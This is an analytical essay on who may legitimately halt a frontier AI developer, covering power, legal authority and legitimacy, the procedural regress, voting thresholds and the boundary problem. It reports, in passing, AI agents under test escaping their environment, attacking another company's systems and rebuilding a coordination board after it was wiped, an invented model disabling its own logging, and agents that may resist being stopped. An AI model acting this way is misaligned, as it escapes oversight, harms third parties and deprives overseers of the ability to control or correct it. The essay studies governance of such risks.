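# Who May Halt a Frontier AI Developer: Public Votes, Consortium Decisions and the Authority Behind Them

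## What a decision to halt a developer involves

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A halt is an order or agreement that stops such a company from training, releasing or operating a model. Who may impose a halt became a practical question during 2026. A US government order in June led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, and in September the chief executives of several developers called for a slower pace. Disagreements about halts involve engineering, law and political philosophy, and many arise because people use the same word for different things.

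California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties. Because the definition includes developers that have only begun training, the statute covers a company before it has a finished model that anyone could test. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, though, and a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions still fit.

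### What there is to stop

Developers build a model in stages. They collect and clean data, then run pre-training, a large computation in which the model learns general patterns from that data. They then use post-training to make the model useful and add safety features. After that, the company may use the model internally, release it to customers, and continue to monitor and update it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these steps overlap and repeat, and that pre-training is especially sensitive to policies on access to computing power. A government that controls the supply of chips can therefore restrict pre-training, but it may not be able to restrict later stages in the same way.

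*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for an imagined government-run effort to build very capable AI, places checkpoints before pre-training, between pre-training and post-training, and before internal use. It also notes that if the data centre has no outside connection, for security, nobody can shut it down remotely, and even a president's order has to go through a designated person inside.

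Under a ban on release, the developer's staff can still use the model, including to build its successor. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. Someone who fears the next model more than the present one would want to stop internal use as well.

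Systems already in operation are even harder to halt. If the developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people hold copies that an order to the developer cannot recall. AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools with little human involvement, are also difficult to stop. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out that an agent may operate across several companies' services, so stopping it on one leaves it running on another, and that a capable agent may resist being stopped.

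### Halts, restrictions and pacing

A restriction limits what a developer may build, release or run, short of a halt. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, without necessarily stopping anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He defined it as companies taking enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but asked for legislation that includes speed limits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

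*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more exactly, as moderating *when* AIs above a specified capability level come into being within a jurisdiction. Under this definition, the line between pacing and halting is less clear than Amodei's wording suggests. A rule that nobody may pass a certain level until the checks are complete paces the industry as a whole but halts the company that reaches that level early.

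A measure that its drafters call a restriction can likewise become a halt, depending on how it affects a particular developer. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) would have states prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, track chips so that only monitored data centers receive them, and limit research that would let developers get round the threshold. The ceiling might never affect a small company, but it would force a company halfway through a larger run to stop. The June order against Anthropic barred only foreign nationals, but it became a halt because the company could not sort its users by nationality.

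### Power, legal authority and legitimacy

A body has the power to stop a developer if it can in fact make the developer stop. It has legal authority if courts and officials recognise its power to decide as valid. It has legitimacy, in the sense used here, if it has the moral right to decide for others. People confuse the three because most working institutions claim all of them, so some invented cases may help.

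A saboteur stops a training run by cutting the electricity to a data centre. The saboteur had the power to stop the run, but no law allowed it, and nobody had given the saboteur the right to decide the matter on everyone's behalf.

Suppose generals seize a country and decree, in a form its courts accept, that a developer on another continent must stop training. The developer has no staff, servers or money within their reach, so it carries on. The generals have legal authority at home, but they have no power over the developer and, on most views, no moral right to govern.

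The elected ministers whom the generals drove out might make the same demand from exile. The country's courts no longer recognise their orders, and its police will not act on them. Many people would still say that the ministers have the right to decide for the country. If so, the ministers have legitimacy but no legal authority or power to enforce their orders.

In real cases, the power to stop an AI system and the legal authority to do so often do not go together. Perez examined some 1,400 reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents, had two language models from different companies code them independently under a protocol fixed in advance, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, somebody usually had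 the practical means to intervene but no clear legal authority to use them. With vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the means were mostly missing. The coding relies on after-the-fact judgements about what could have happened, and the incidents involve AI in use, so the figures cannot simply be applied to training runs. They do suggest that new legal powers and new technical controls would fix different cases, and that neither would fix them all.

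That count leaves out legitimacy, which was the subject of the sharpest reply to Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, then asked who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself, given that Amodei's own company was winning the race at the time. A developer has the power and the legal right to slow its own work, but that gives it no obvious right to set the speed for everybody else.

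The White House accord of September 2026 could similarly be mistaken for a source of authority over companies that did not sign it. Six AI companies signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, while the headline of Free Press Journal's report on the signing (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding". A promise can create a moral duty for the six companies that made it, but that duty does not give anyone a right to command a company that did not sign.

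### Building, checking and stopping

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of who holds these powers today. Its central observation is that different groups hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them. Companies build and make their own decisions. Independent evaluators can examine systems and warn of dangers but cannot stop anything. Investors could price in the risk but more often reward speed. Governments can regulate, but only inside their borders.

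The paper also separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor or shut down the system. Institutional control means that an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should happen, so it is missing if nobody is entitled to press the off-switch. Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on institutional control and assume the engineering is in place, though they admit that engineering is half the problem.

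The paper proposes a supervisor inside each developer. Anthropic has already promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The paper would add funding that the supervised company does not control and a power to act, both of which bank supervisors have and those evaluators lack. The supervisor could stop activities on a short published list: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The paper calls for further rules to be in place before anyone uses this power. These rules would set the evidence needed for a stop and how long it lasts, allow a brief emergency stop that lapses unless the independent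 body extends it, and give the developer a quick appeal.

The diagnosis largely fits Perez's legal findings. Of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed from the United States, Europe and Asia, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and the June order rested on export-control powers because no dedicated regime for AI existed. "No structure" is perhaps a little strong, since an outside authority did impose that order on a developer, but the order was improvised.

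The remedy has thinner support. The paper collects fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the bank examiner, but presents them as illustrations, not as proof that the arrangements would transfer to AI. It also discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The paper acknowledges that, until a legislature acts, the supervisor's power to stop a developer would come from a contract with that developer. A developer that stood to lose years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract does not reach. The paper answers that bank supervision began this way too. When the country had no central bank, New York's banks policed one another through a shared clearing house, which inspected members and could suspend or expel any that failed inspection; legislation came later. That is a fair reply about how institutions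 start, but it leaves open whether the supervisor could enforce a stop before legislation passes.

### Three routes and their parts

A public vote, a multi-stakeholder body or a consortium could decide to halt a developer. In a public vote, the eligible voters of a state or country answer a question put to them. A multi-stakeholder body is a panel whose members represent different interests, such as companies, governments, scientists and the public. A consortium is a group of developers or states that agree to be bound by joint decisions. Much of its appeal is that competitors could slow down together. According to Axios, the more than 1,200 AI company employees who petitioned for an international pacing effort in July 2026 said that no company could risk slowing down alone.

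Opinion polls and company commitments can resemble these routes, but they are not decisions to halt a developer. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of US adults said that development should be paused. The poll was not a binding vote, and no official had to act on the result. The White House accord commits companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, which fall short of a joint decision to stop one of them.

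Each route to a halt needs the same elements but provides them differently. The entries below describe typical forms, and individual proposals may differ.

| Part | Public vote | Multi-stakeholder body | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A constitution or statute that provides for the vote | A statute, a government appointment or a contract | The members' own agreement, or a treaty |
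| Membership | Eligible voters of a place | Holders of seats for particular interests | Developers or states that have joined |
| Trigger | Enough signatures, or a referral by a legislature | A test result, an incident or a formal request | An event the members named in advance |
| Decision rule | Usually a majority of votes cast | A majority, two thirds or a single veto | Often more than a bare majority |
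| Enforcement | Courts and officials | A regulator, or penalties under the contract | Penalties, expulsion or loss of shared benefits |
| Restart condition | Terms in the measure, or another vote | A finding by the panel that the fault is gone | A joint finding, or an expiry date |

The decision rule has to specify whether development continues or stays stopped by default if the body reaches no decision. A deadlock therefore has the same effect as a decision for the option the body's founders chose.

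Drafters tend to neglect to specify what should trigger a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the safety policies that developers publish, faulted one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without saying what would make a pause necessary or how it would proceed. Even when the trigger is well written, somebody has to recognise the event. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of their environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

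Enforcing a halt on training begins with finding the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that a workable pause needs technical means of containment, a way to trace computing hardware, and a regulator with authority to act on the results. Without hardware records, the regulator has to rely on the developer's own account.

Restart conditions get the least attention. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey gives a complete account of when operation may resume. The OpenAI case shows why that matters. The company paused its own model training after the breach, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. At one point it had also rebuilt the service its agents were misusing and wiped the message board they used to coordinate. The evaluations then restarted without the behaviour having been corrected, and within days the agents had built a new board.

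### A panel of five

One invented case makes the answers to these questions easier to compare. A developer is three months into a five-month training run. Testers give a saved copy of the unfinished model a routine programming task, and during the task the model switches off the logging that records its actions. The test's published terms count this as a failure. Using a failed test as the trigger for a halt is an established idea. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out a scheme for developers based on evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

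The testers take the result to a panel and ask it to stop the run. The panel has five members: a government official, an independent scientist, a member of the public chosen by lot, an employee of a rival developer, and a nominee of the developer whose run is in question. (Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body of five to seven members that would exclude the last two, since no laboratory under judgement would have a seat. It would publish findings but could not stop a run.) The developer objects that the test was badly designed and that its engineers can correct the fault while training continues. The testers reply that a model able to hide its actions may also hide whether the correction worked.

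If it stopped, the developer would lose money and perhaps its lead, though the saved copy would preserve the first three months of work. The rival's employee stands to gain from a halt, and the developer's nominee stands to lose. Nobody has yet told the panel how many votes a halt requires, or whether the run continues while the members debate.

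## Who authorises the body that decides

The panel of five can vote on how many votes a halt needs only if its members agree on how many votes would carry that decision. If they disagree about this too, another vote will not help. The developer can go further and ask who gave five people the right to stop its training run, and who gave that right to whoever appointed them.

### The regress in steps

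The procedural regress is the problem that a procedure needs authorising by an earlier procedure, which needs authorising in turn. A developer's lawyer might set it out like this:

1. A halt binds a developer only if a valid procedure produced it.
2. A procedure is valid only if some person, body or rule with the authority to do so authorised it.
3. That person, body or rule has this authority only if an earlier valid procedure conferred it.
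4. Behind any binding halt there must therefore be a chain of earlier procedures. The chain goes on for ever, comes back to a procedure already in it, or stops at something that nothing authorised.
5. An endless chain, a circle and an arbitrary stopping point all fail to confer authority.
6. So no halt binds any developer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that some halt could bind must reject at least one of them. Whether a reply succeeds depends partly on whether "bind" means legally or morally, since a reply can defend a halt's legal authority without defending its legitimacy.

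Real chains of authority eventually end. If the US Congress created the panel by statute, the panel's authority would rest on Congress's power to legislate, which comes from the Constitution. A convention in Philadelphia drafted the Constitution in 1787. The states had sent delegates to revise an earlier agreement, the Articles of Confederation, which allowed changes only if every state's legislature consented. The convention instead wrote a new document that would take effect among the states that approved it once nine of the thirteen had done so, although no earlier rule allowed this.

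### Rousseau, Sieyès and Jennings

If people disagree at every stage, the philosopher Thomas Christiano wrote, "we will be unable to stop the regress of procedures." The economist and philosopher Franz Dietrich explains in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* (2005) that going up a level tends to make matters worse because procedures can be more numerous and more complicated than the options they are meant to choose between. The panel has two options, to stop the run or let it continue, but five possible thresholds and any number of ways to choose among them. People who could not agree on a threshold are unlikely to agree on a method for picking one. Even if they did, the method might select, by a narrow margin, a threshold that most of them think is wrong.

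In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a people needs public spirit to give itself good laws, but acquires that spirit by living under good laws. His solution was a lawgiver, a wise outsider who drafts the laws but has no right to enact them. Because the lawgiver can neither command the people nor yet persuade them, he claims the backing of the gods. Developers founding a consortium face a smaller version of this problem. They might trust a common umpire after it had worked well for some years, but it cannot start work until they trust it.

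Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a pamphleteer of the French Revolution, argued that the chain of authorisation ends with the people. *Referendums as Representative Democracy* (Trueblood, 2024) describes his distinction between constituent power, which creates a constitution, and constituted powers, such as legislatures, which act within its limits. In his account, constituent power comes before everything else, stands above the law and belongs to the people, who need nobody's permission to use it.

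The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people." This is known as the boundary problem. It applies to Sieyès because he traces authority back to the nation and stops there, which assumes somebody else has already decided who belongs to the nation.

Trueblood argues that the people can be the ultimate source of authority even if no decision is so fundamental that only voters may take it. Many scholars infer from Sieyès's division that some decisions are that fundamental, and many constitutions reflect this inference. If Trueblood is right, the importance of halting a frontier developer does not alone show that the question must go to a referendum, and an ordinary legislature may be able to decide it.

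The same tradition limits what a legislature may delegate. John Locke held that a legislature's power is delegated by the people and that it cannot transfer lawmaking to anyone else. A statute that let a panel judge whether a model had failed a published test would probably survive this objection, because the legislature would already have made the rule. The objection would be much stronger against letting a consortium of developers write the rules for the whole industry.

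### Authority borrowed from the developer

People often confuse the regress with a more ordinary fault, in which a check gets its authority from the party it is supposed to check. A developer's board might, for example, pass a resolution creating a safety committee with power to stop training runs. The law recognises the board, and the board has authorised the committee, so the committee's legal authority is as well founded as that of most bodies. But the board can repeal the resolution the day after the committee first uses its power. A self-appointed group of scientists has the opposite problem, because the developer cannot dissolve it but nobody has authorised it to stop anything.

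Company-run consultations are a mild example of participants depending on a company for their authority. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe experiments in which Meta held citizens' assemblies and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model. They argue that the company typically decides who may take part and which questions they may consider, and keeps the right to judge whether their recommendations are feasible. They want outsiders to be able to contest a company's decisions as well as contribute to them, and they list a separation of powers among the conditions for this.

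If the panel needed authority that no other body had granted, the developer would fail the same test. Its existence as a company, its title to its data centres and its contracts with chip suppliers all depend on courts and statutes, and the regress applies to these as much as to the panel. The developer might answer that it commands nobody, and that people need authority to give orders but not to go about their business. This answer has some force, because it puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to impose the halt. But it does not show that nobody could meet that burden. The developer is also asking for more than to be left alone, since it relies on courts to keep other people off its property.

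What the panel needs is authority that the developer cannot cancel. That is a weaker requirement than authority which never came from the developer at all. When a company borrows money, its own signature gives the bank the right to demand repayment, yet the company cannot withdraw that right once the demand becomes inconvenient. A developer could create a check on itself in the same way. The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose meets the requirement only if the developer cannot escape the contract behind it. (Panels that developers pay for can also depend on them in subtler ways.)

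A body can therefore be independent of the developer. But the panel also needs a right to decide, which independence alone does not give it, since the self-appointed scientists are independent too. Philosophers have proposed several sources of that right.

### What officials accept

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal philosopher, accepted that each legal rule is valid because a higher rule authorised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains that this chain of authorisation ends at a constitution that no higher rule authorised. The US Constitution's claim to be the supreme law cannot supply the missing authority, because any document can contain that claim. Kelsen argued that anyone who treats the system as law has to presuppose that its first constitution is valid, and he called the content of this presupposition the basic norm. In *The Dynamic Aspect of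 Law*, Kelsen writes that the creation of law starts from the basic norm, which neither custom nor any legal body creates.

A developer might decline to presuppose it. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), relied on something more solid, the behaviour of officials. In a working legal system, judges and other officials share a practice of treating certain sources as law, and Hart called the rule they follow the rule of recognition. Legislatures make laws, and other laws empower legislatures. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* presents the rule of recognition as the place where Hart's theory stops this regress, because it determines which rules and bodies have legal status in the first place. For Hart, the rule rested only on officials' acceptance, and it made no sense to ask whether it was itself valid, much as nobody could use the standard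 metre bar in Paris to check the bar's own length.

Only officials can create legal rules, but people become officials only through a legal rule, so it is unclear how either could come first. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro thinks this puzzle can be solved in the general way Hart wanted, but that Hart's own solution fails. Kramer, in *In Defense of Hart*, rejects Shapiro's critique. A dispute over a halt is unlikely to depend on which of them is right, since a court can usually tell what other officials treat as law without a theory of how that practice began.

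A developer that challenged the panel in court would therefore gain nothing by raising the events of 1787. The judge would ask whether a statute created the panel and whether the panel had acted within that statute. Export-control law gave the June order against Anthropic this kind of legal basis, although the law was an awkward fit. A panel that relied only on its members' reputations would have no legal basis, and an international body would need a separate one in each country where it wanted courts to act.

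All of this concerns legal authority. The generals who seized a country have legal authority under Hart's account, but a local developer could still deny that they had any right to give it orders.

### Equal say

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, looks for the missing right in how people treat one another when they disagree. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he assumes that most disagreement about rights is reasonable and in good faith, and will persist. People still need to act together, so they need a procedure that settles their dispute without reopening it, and reasons for that procedure that both sides can accept.

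This rules out some arguments about the panel's threshold. The rival's employee cannot defend a one-vote threshold by saying it would produce many halts, because that assumes halts are desirable, which people who think halts are usually a mistake would dispute. The employee could argue that a low threshold is more likely to reach the right answer, whatever that is, or that it gives each member a fairer say.

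Christiano aimed his objection about the endless chain at Waldron, who replied that Christiano had never shown the regress to be vicious. Some endless series are harmless. The whole numbers never end, for example, but people can still count to five. Waldron also addressed the blunter objection that if people disagree about procedures as much as about substance, they may as well take a stand on the substance. He answered that somebody has to design a procedure in any case, and that disagreement brings in considerations, such as fairness and participation, that do not arise when people argue only about the right outcome. In a companion piece, *Disagreement and Response* (2006), he noted that many people think different considerations apply when choosing a procedure for choosing procedures. If so, a quarrel about the halt need not repeat itself in the same form at each level.

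Waldron favours majority voting. He argues, in a passage that Eisgruber (2012) quotes in *Democracy and Disagreement*, that majority decision respects people by giving equal weight to each person's view.

David Estlund, another philosopher of democracy, thinks this cannot be the whole story. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, finds three claims in Waldron's work that do not fit together:

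- Political power is legitimate only if it has a basis beyond reasonable objection.
- People can reasonably object to every position about fairness, justice and legitimacy.
- Fair majority procedures produce legitimate decisions.

The first two claims together imply that no authority is legitimate, which contradicts the third. Estlund would give up the claim about universal reasonable objection. He argues that some objections must not count even though they are neither crazy nor vicious, and admits that it can be unseemly to say this of a fellow citizen's sincere view. The developer's complaint that a halt would cost it money is not enough to veto the panel's whole procedure, but its complaint that a rival's employee has a vote deserves an answer. It is hard to settle who should decide which objections count, and that question could restart the regress.

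Estlund also doubts that fairness explains the value of voting. A coin flip is fair to everyone, yet nobody would want to decide legislation, or a halt, that way. Waldron defends majority rule on the ground that it gives each person the greatest equal chance of casting the decisive vote. Estlund replies that fairness does not explain why this chance should matter, and that the idea favours very small assemblies, where each vote is more likely to be decisive. By that measure a panel of five would be better than a parliament, which a defender of equal say for citizens surely did not intend.

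Christiano criticises Waldron but also defends equal say. He later argued in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people cannot easily tell from the results whether a society has given their interests equal weight, but they can see whether everyone had an equal vote. On this view, a developer that defied a halt passed by an elected legislature would be putting its own judgement above that of its fellow citizens. The argument applies to the panel of five only if the legislature created the panel and can correct or abolish it, because five seats, two of them held by companies, do not on their own give citizens anything like an equal say.

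In *Turtles all the way down*, Bellamy (2016) answers the objection that appealing to disagreement is self-defeating once people disagree about everything. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, he argues that politics is involved at every level. Any legal order must first provide stable authority, in a way that recognises people's disagreements and does not simply coerce them. This gives existing institutions, such as elected parliaments, an advantage over a newly created panel.

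The argument from equal say has less force for people who do not want a common decision at all. Waldron gives the example of John Brown, the American abolitionist, who would rather act alone against slavery than accept what the political process of his day was producing. A state that prefers to keep developing AI by itself, whatever the others decide, is in the same position towards a consortium it has not joined, so the argument does not apply to it.

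### Helping people act on reasons they already have

On Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a body may need no authorisation. A ship's captain already has good reason to keep off the rocks. If the captain is more likely to do so by following a harbour pilot's directions than by working out a route alone, the pilot has authority over the captain about the route. Raz called this the normal way to justify authority, which is to show that people act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they obey than if they decide case by case. On this account, the second premise of the regress is false, because the pilot's authority comes from what the pilot can do for the captain.

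The developer in the panel's case already has reason to stop training a model that switches off its own logging. Its engineers know the model best, but they want to finish the run, and they may feel that stopping would let a less careful developer take the lead. A panel with information from several companies and no stake in the run might well judge better than the engineers.

It is far from certain that the panel would judge better. The developer denies it by saying that the test was badly designed, and Raz's account does not say who settles that dispute. His account also makes the panel's authority vary by developer and by subject. The panel could have authority over a careless developer but not over one whose own judgement was better, or over logging failures but not over the company's finances. Two competent panels might also both meet Raz's condition for authority and give opposite orders.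 He partly deals with this by holding that a body usually needs some actual power before it can coordinate people, but legitimacy then depends partly on who happens to be in charge.

Raz later added the condition that the matter must not be one where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, as it is when choosing a spouse. Whether to continue a training run that may endanger other people does not seem to be such a matter, so the condition gives the developer little protection. Estlund's principle gives it more, because he holds that nobody has authority over others unless the arrangement can be reconciled with their reasonable will, and superior judgement does not guarantee that.

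### Acting first and ratifying later

Another reply is to accept an imperfect start. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, wants a rapid worldwide consultation on what AI should be allowed to do. Her Noema article *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes starting with AI platforms, since companies such as OpenAI and Google already reach hundreds of millions of people. Their models would gather opinions and produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then test and enrich the draft in online discussions. Later, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier work.

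She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because the users of these platforms may not represent humanity. She defends it by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, but "we did not retroactively void those constitutions". Later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion.

The history suggests that people can come to have good reason to respect an institution that began badly. It does not show that the original decision bound the people it shut out, which is what she needs to show. American women won the national right to vote in 1920, too late to help a woman who had lived under the Constitution in 1790 and had no part in making it.

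Timing matters even more with a halt, because much of the effect comes before anyone can ratify it. If a developer loses its lead during a four-month stop, a global assembly's approval two years later will not make the stop any easier to justify to the company at the time. Later disapproval is no more useful if the run is allowed to continue and the model escapes its supervisors. Ratification therefore works best for short halts that lapse unless a better-authorised body confirms them, like the emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. The confirming body also needs authority, so the regress can extend to later bodies as well as earlier ones, but a working legislature or court can often take up the matter before the halt expires.

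Landemore's plan also depends on the developers, at least at first. She recognises that if a single model wrote a single draft, everything in it would be traceable to the lab that built the model. She therefore suggests having several models argue with one another, though she admits that a small number of labs would still control them. As a stronger safeguard, she proposes that governments provide funding and official standing, and that the United Nations convene the final assembly. The resulting document would have moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court would enforce it. It could guide a body with the power to halt a developer, but would not have that power itself.

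### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

Economists have asked a more modest question about choosing procedures: once a group has a voting rule, would it use that rule to get rid of it? Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a rule self-stable if the answer is no. Suppose a change needs *s* votes out of *n*. The rule is self-stable if, for every alternative rule *s′*, fewer than *s* voters prefer *s′* to *s*. In symbols, with *U*ᵢ(*s*) for how much voter *i* values living under rule *s*:

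#{ *i* : *U*ᵢ(*s′*) > *U*ᵢ(*s*) } < *s*, for every *s′* ≠ *s*

California's threshold for approving school bonds was unstable. Bond measures needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition to change that requirement needed only a simple majority. In 2000, a proposition to lower it to 55 per cent passed with 53.4 per cent, which was below both the old threshold and the new one.

To apply the test to the panel, suppose that its members have settled views on how many votes should be needed to halt any developer. The rival's employee wants one, the scientist two, the official and the member of the public three each, and the developer's nominee all five. Each member prefers thresholds closer to their own favourite. The threshold in force also applies to votes on replacing it.

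| Threshold in force | Replacement with most support | Members who prefer the replacement | Votes needed to replace | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4: everyone except the rival's employee | 1 | No |
| 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3: official, member of the public, nominee | 2 | No |
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2: rival's employee, scientist | 3 | Yes |
| 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4: everyone except the nominee | 4 | No |
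| 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 (tied with 3 and 2) | 4: everyone except the nominee | 5 | Yes |

A panel that starts with either "3 of 5" or "5 of 5" will keep it. Four members would like to drop "5 of 5", but under that rule the nominee can block any change to the threshold as well as any halt. This gives the developer a veto that makes the check useless. Stability rules out the other three thresholds, but the choice between these two depends on whoever set the panel up.

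Barberà and Jackson do not simply assume what voters want from a rule, as this example does. In their model, each voter *i* expects to favour a future change with probability *p*ᵢ, gains 1 when the vote goes their way and 0 when it does not. The expected value of a rule is then:

*U*ᵢ(*s*) = *p*ᵢ × Pr(at least *s* − 1 others favour the change) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × Pr(at most *s* − 1 others favour it)

Each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of voters is odd and all are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is the only self-stable rule, even if each voter has only a 1 per cent chance of wanting any change. Voters this cautious still prefer simple majority to a higher threshold because, whenever the group splits, each of them is more likely to be on the larger side and so wants the larger side to win.

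More varied groups can have several stable rules or none. In one of the paper's examples, five voters have favourite thresholds of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and no rule is stable. If the threshold is three, the three voters who prefer two can lower it. The other two voters are then enough to raise it back to three.

Many constitutions deal with this by making it harder to change the rules than to make ordinary decisions, and Barberà and Jackson prove that every group has at least one stable combination of this kind. For the panel of five, if three votes can change the threshold, only "3 of 5" is stable. If changing it takes four votes, "2 of 5" and "3 of 5" are both stable. If it takes all five, every threshold is stable, because for any replacement, at least one member likes the existing threshold at least as well. The result depends heavily on the amendment rule, which someone also has to choose.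 Barberà and Jackson note that one could add a rule for amending the amendment rule, and so on.

The model also treats winning a vote for change and winning a vote against change as equally valuable. This matters for AI because a panel member may think a missed halt would be far worse than a needless one, and the paper acknowledges that some of its results can fail when people's stakes differ like this. It explains which rules are likely to last but does not claim that they are good, and an unjust rule can last for a long time.

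### Counting preferred procedures

Dietrich tries to avoid choosing a procedure. He assumes that the group's own views about procedure should determine how it turns votes into a decision, so he asks each person how they vote and which procedure they think is right. The group then applies each person's preferred procedure to the same votes and adopts the result that most of those procedures produce.

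In his example, thirty people choose among four candidates. Ten think the candidate with the most first choices should win, ten prefer a points system called the Borda count, and ten prefer the Hare system, which eliminates weak candidates in rounds. Candidate 1 wins under the first method and candidate 2 wins under the other two. Twenty of the thirty people therefore prefer a procedure that selects candidate 2, so candidate 2 wins even though no single procedure has majority support.

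If three of the panel's members vote to halt the run, their votes meet the thresholds of one, two, three and three, but not the nominee's threshold of five. Four of the five preferred procedures therefore produce a halt, so the panel halts the run. If only two members vote to halt, only two of the procedures produce a halt, so the run continues. For yes-or-no questions with an odd number of members, Dietrich's method amounts to using the middle threshold, here three. It chooses between the two rules that satisfy stability, regardless of which one the panel began with.

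Dietrich admits that the method is easy to manipulate. It depends on members reporting the procedure they think is right rather than the one that would help them win. The nominee's preference for unanimity looks very much like an attempt to win. Suppose all five members believed that a halt should take four votes, but three of them badly wanted to stop this particular run. Those three could each claim to favour a threshold of one, and the halt would go through. Dietrich suggests collecting people's views on procedure before anyone knows which case is coming. It is rather late for the panel of five to do this, since its members already know whose training run they are judging.

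His starting assumption, that a group's own views on procedure should govern its decisions, is also open to challenge. He argues for it but does not claim to have proved it, and he mentions that people may lack the competence to judge procedures or may not bother to form honest views about them. A developer that rejected the assumption could reject the result.

Both methods take the five members as given, and changing a single member can change the results. If a second scientist who favours three votes replaced the developer's nominee, all five members would prefer a threshold of four to one of five. They would then reject "5 of 5" under its own rule, leaving only "3 of 5".

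## Who is entitled to take part

Replacing one member of the five-person panel changed which thresholds it would keep, so its membership needs as much justification as its voting rule. A public vote has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the developer in the panel's case has its headquarters in California, is training the model in a data centre beside a small town in another American state, and has users worldwide. If the panel handed the question to the public, someone would have to decide who could vote.

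### Why voters cannot choose themselves

The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that no group can settle the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to it, democratically. To vote on who belongs, its members would first have to decide who may take part in that vote, which is the procedural regress applied to membership. He concluded that the problem is "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory" (quoted in Song, 2012, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*).

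Robert Dahl, another theorist of democracy, had complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers almost entirely neglected the question. The economist Joseph Schumpeter would let each society define its people however it liked. Dahl objected that on this view Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. If that is absurd, people can criticise an electorate on democratic grounds even though no vote could have created it. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, likewise thinks Whelan gave up too soon, because Whelan overlooked the difference between democracy as a method of deciding and as an ideal.

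Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that the choice of voters must be settled together with where and to whom the decisions apply and which issues the body may decide. Oxford City Council, for example, decides about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services. Similarly, a town might be the right electorate to decide on a data centre's noise but not on the safety of the model inside it.

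### Everyone affected

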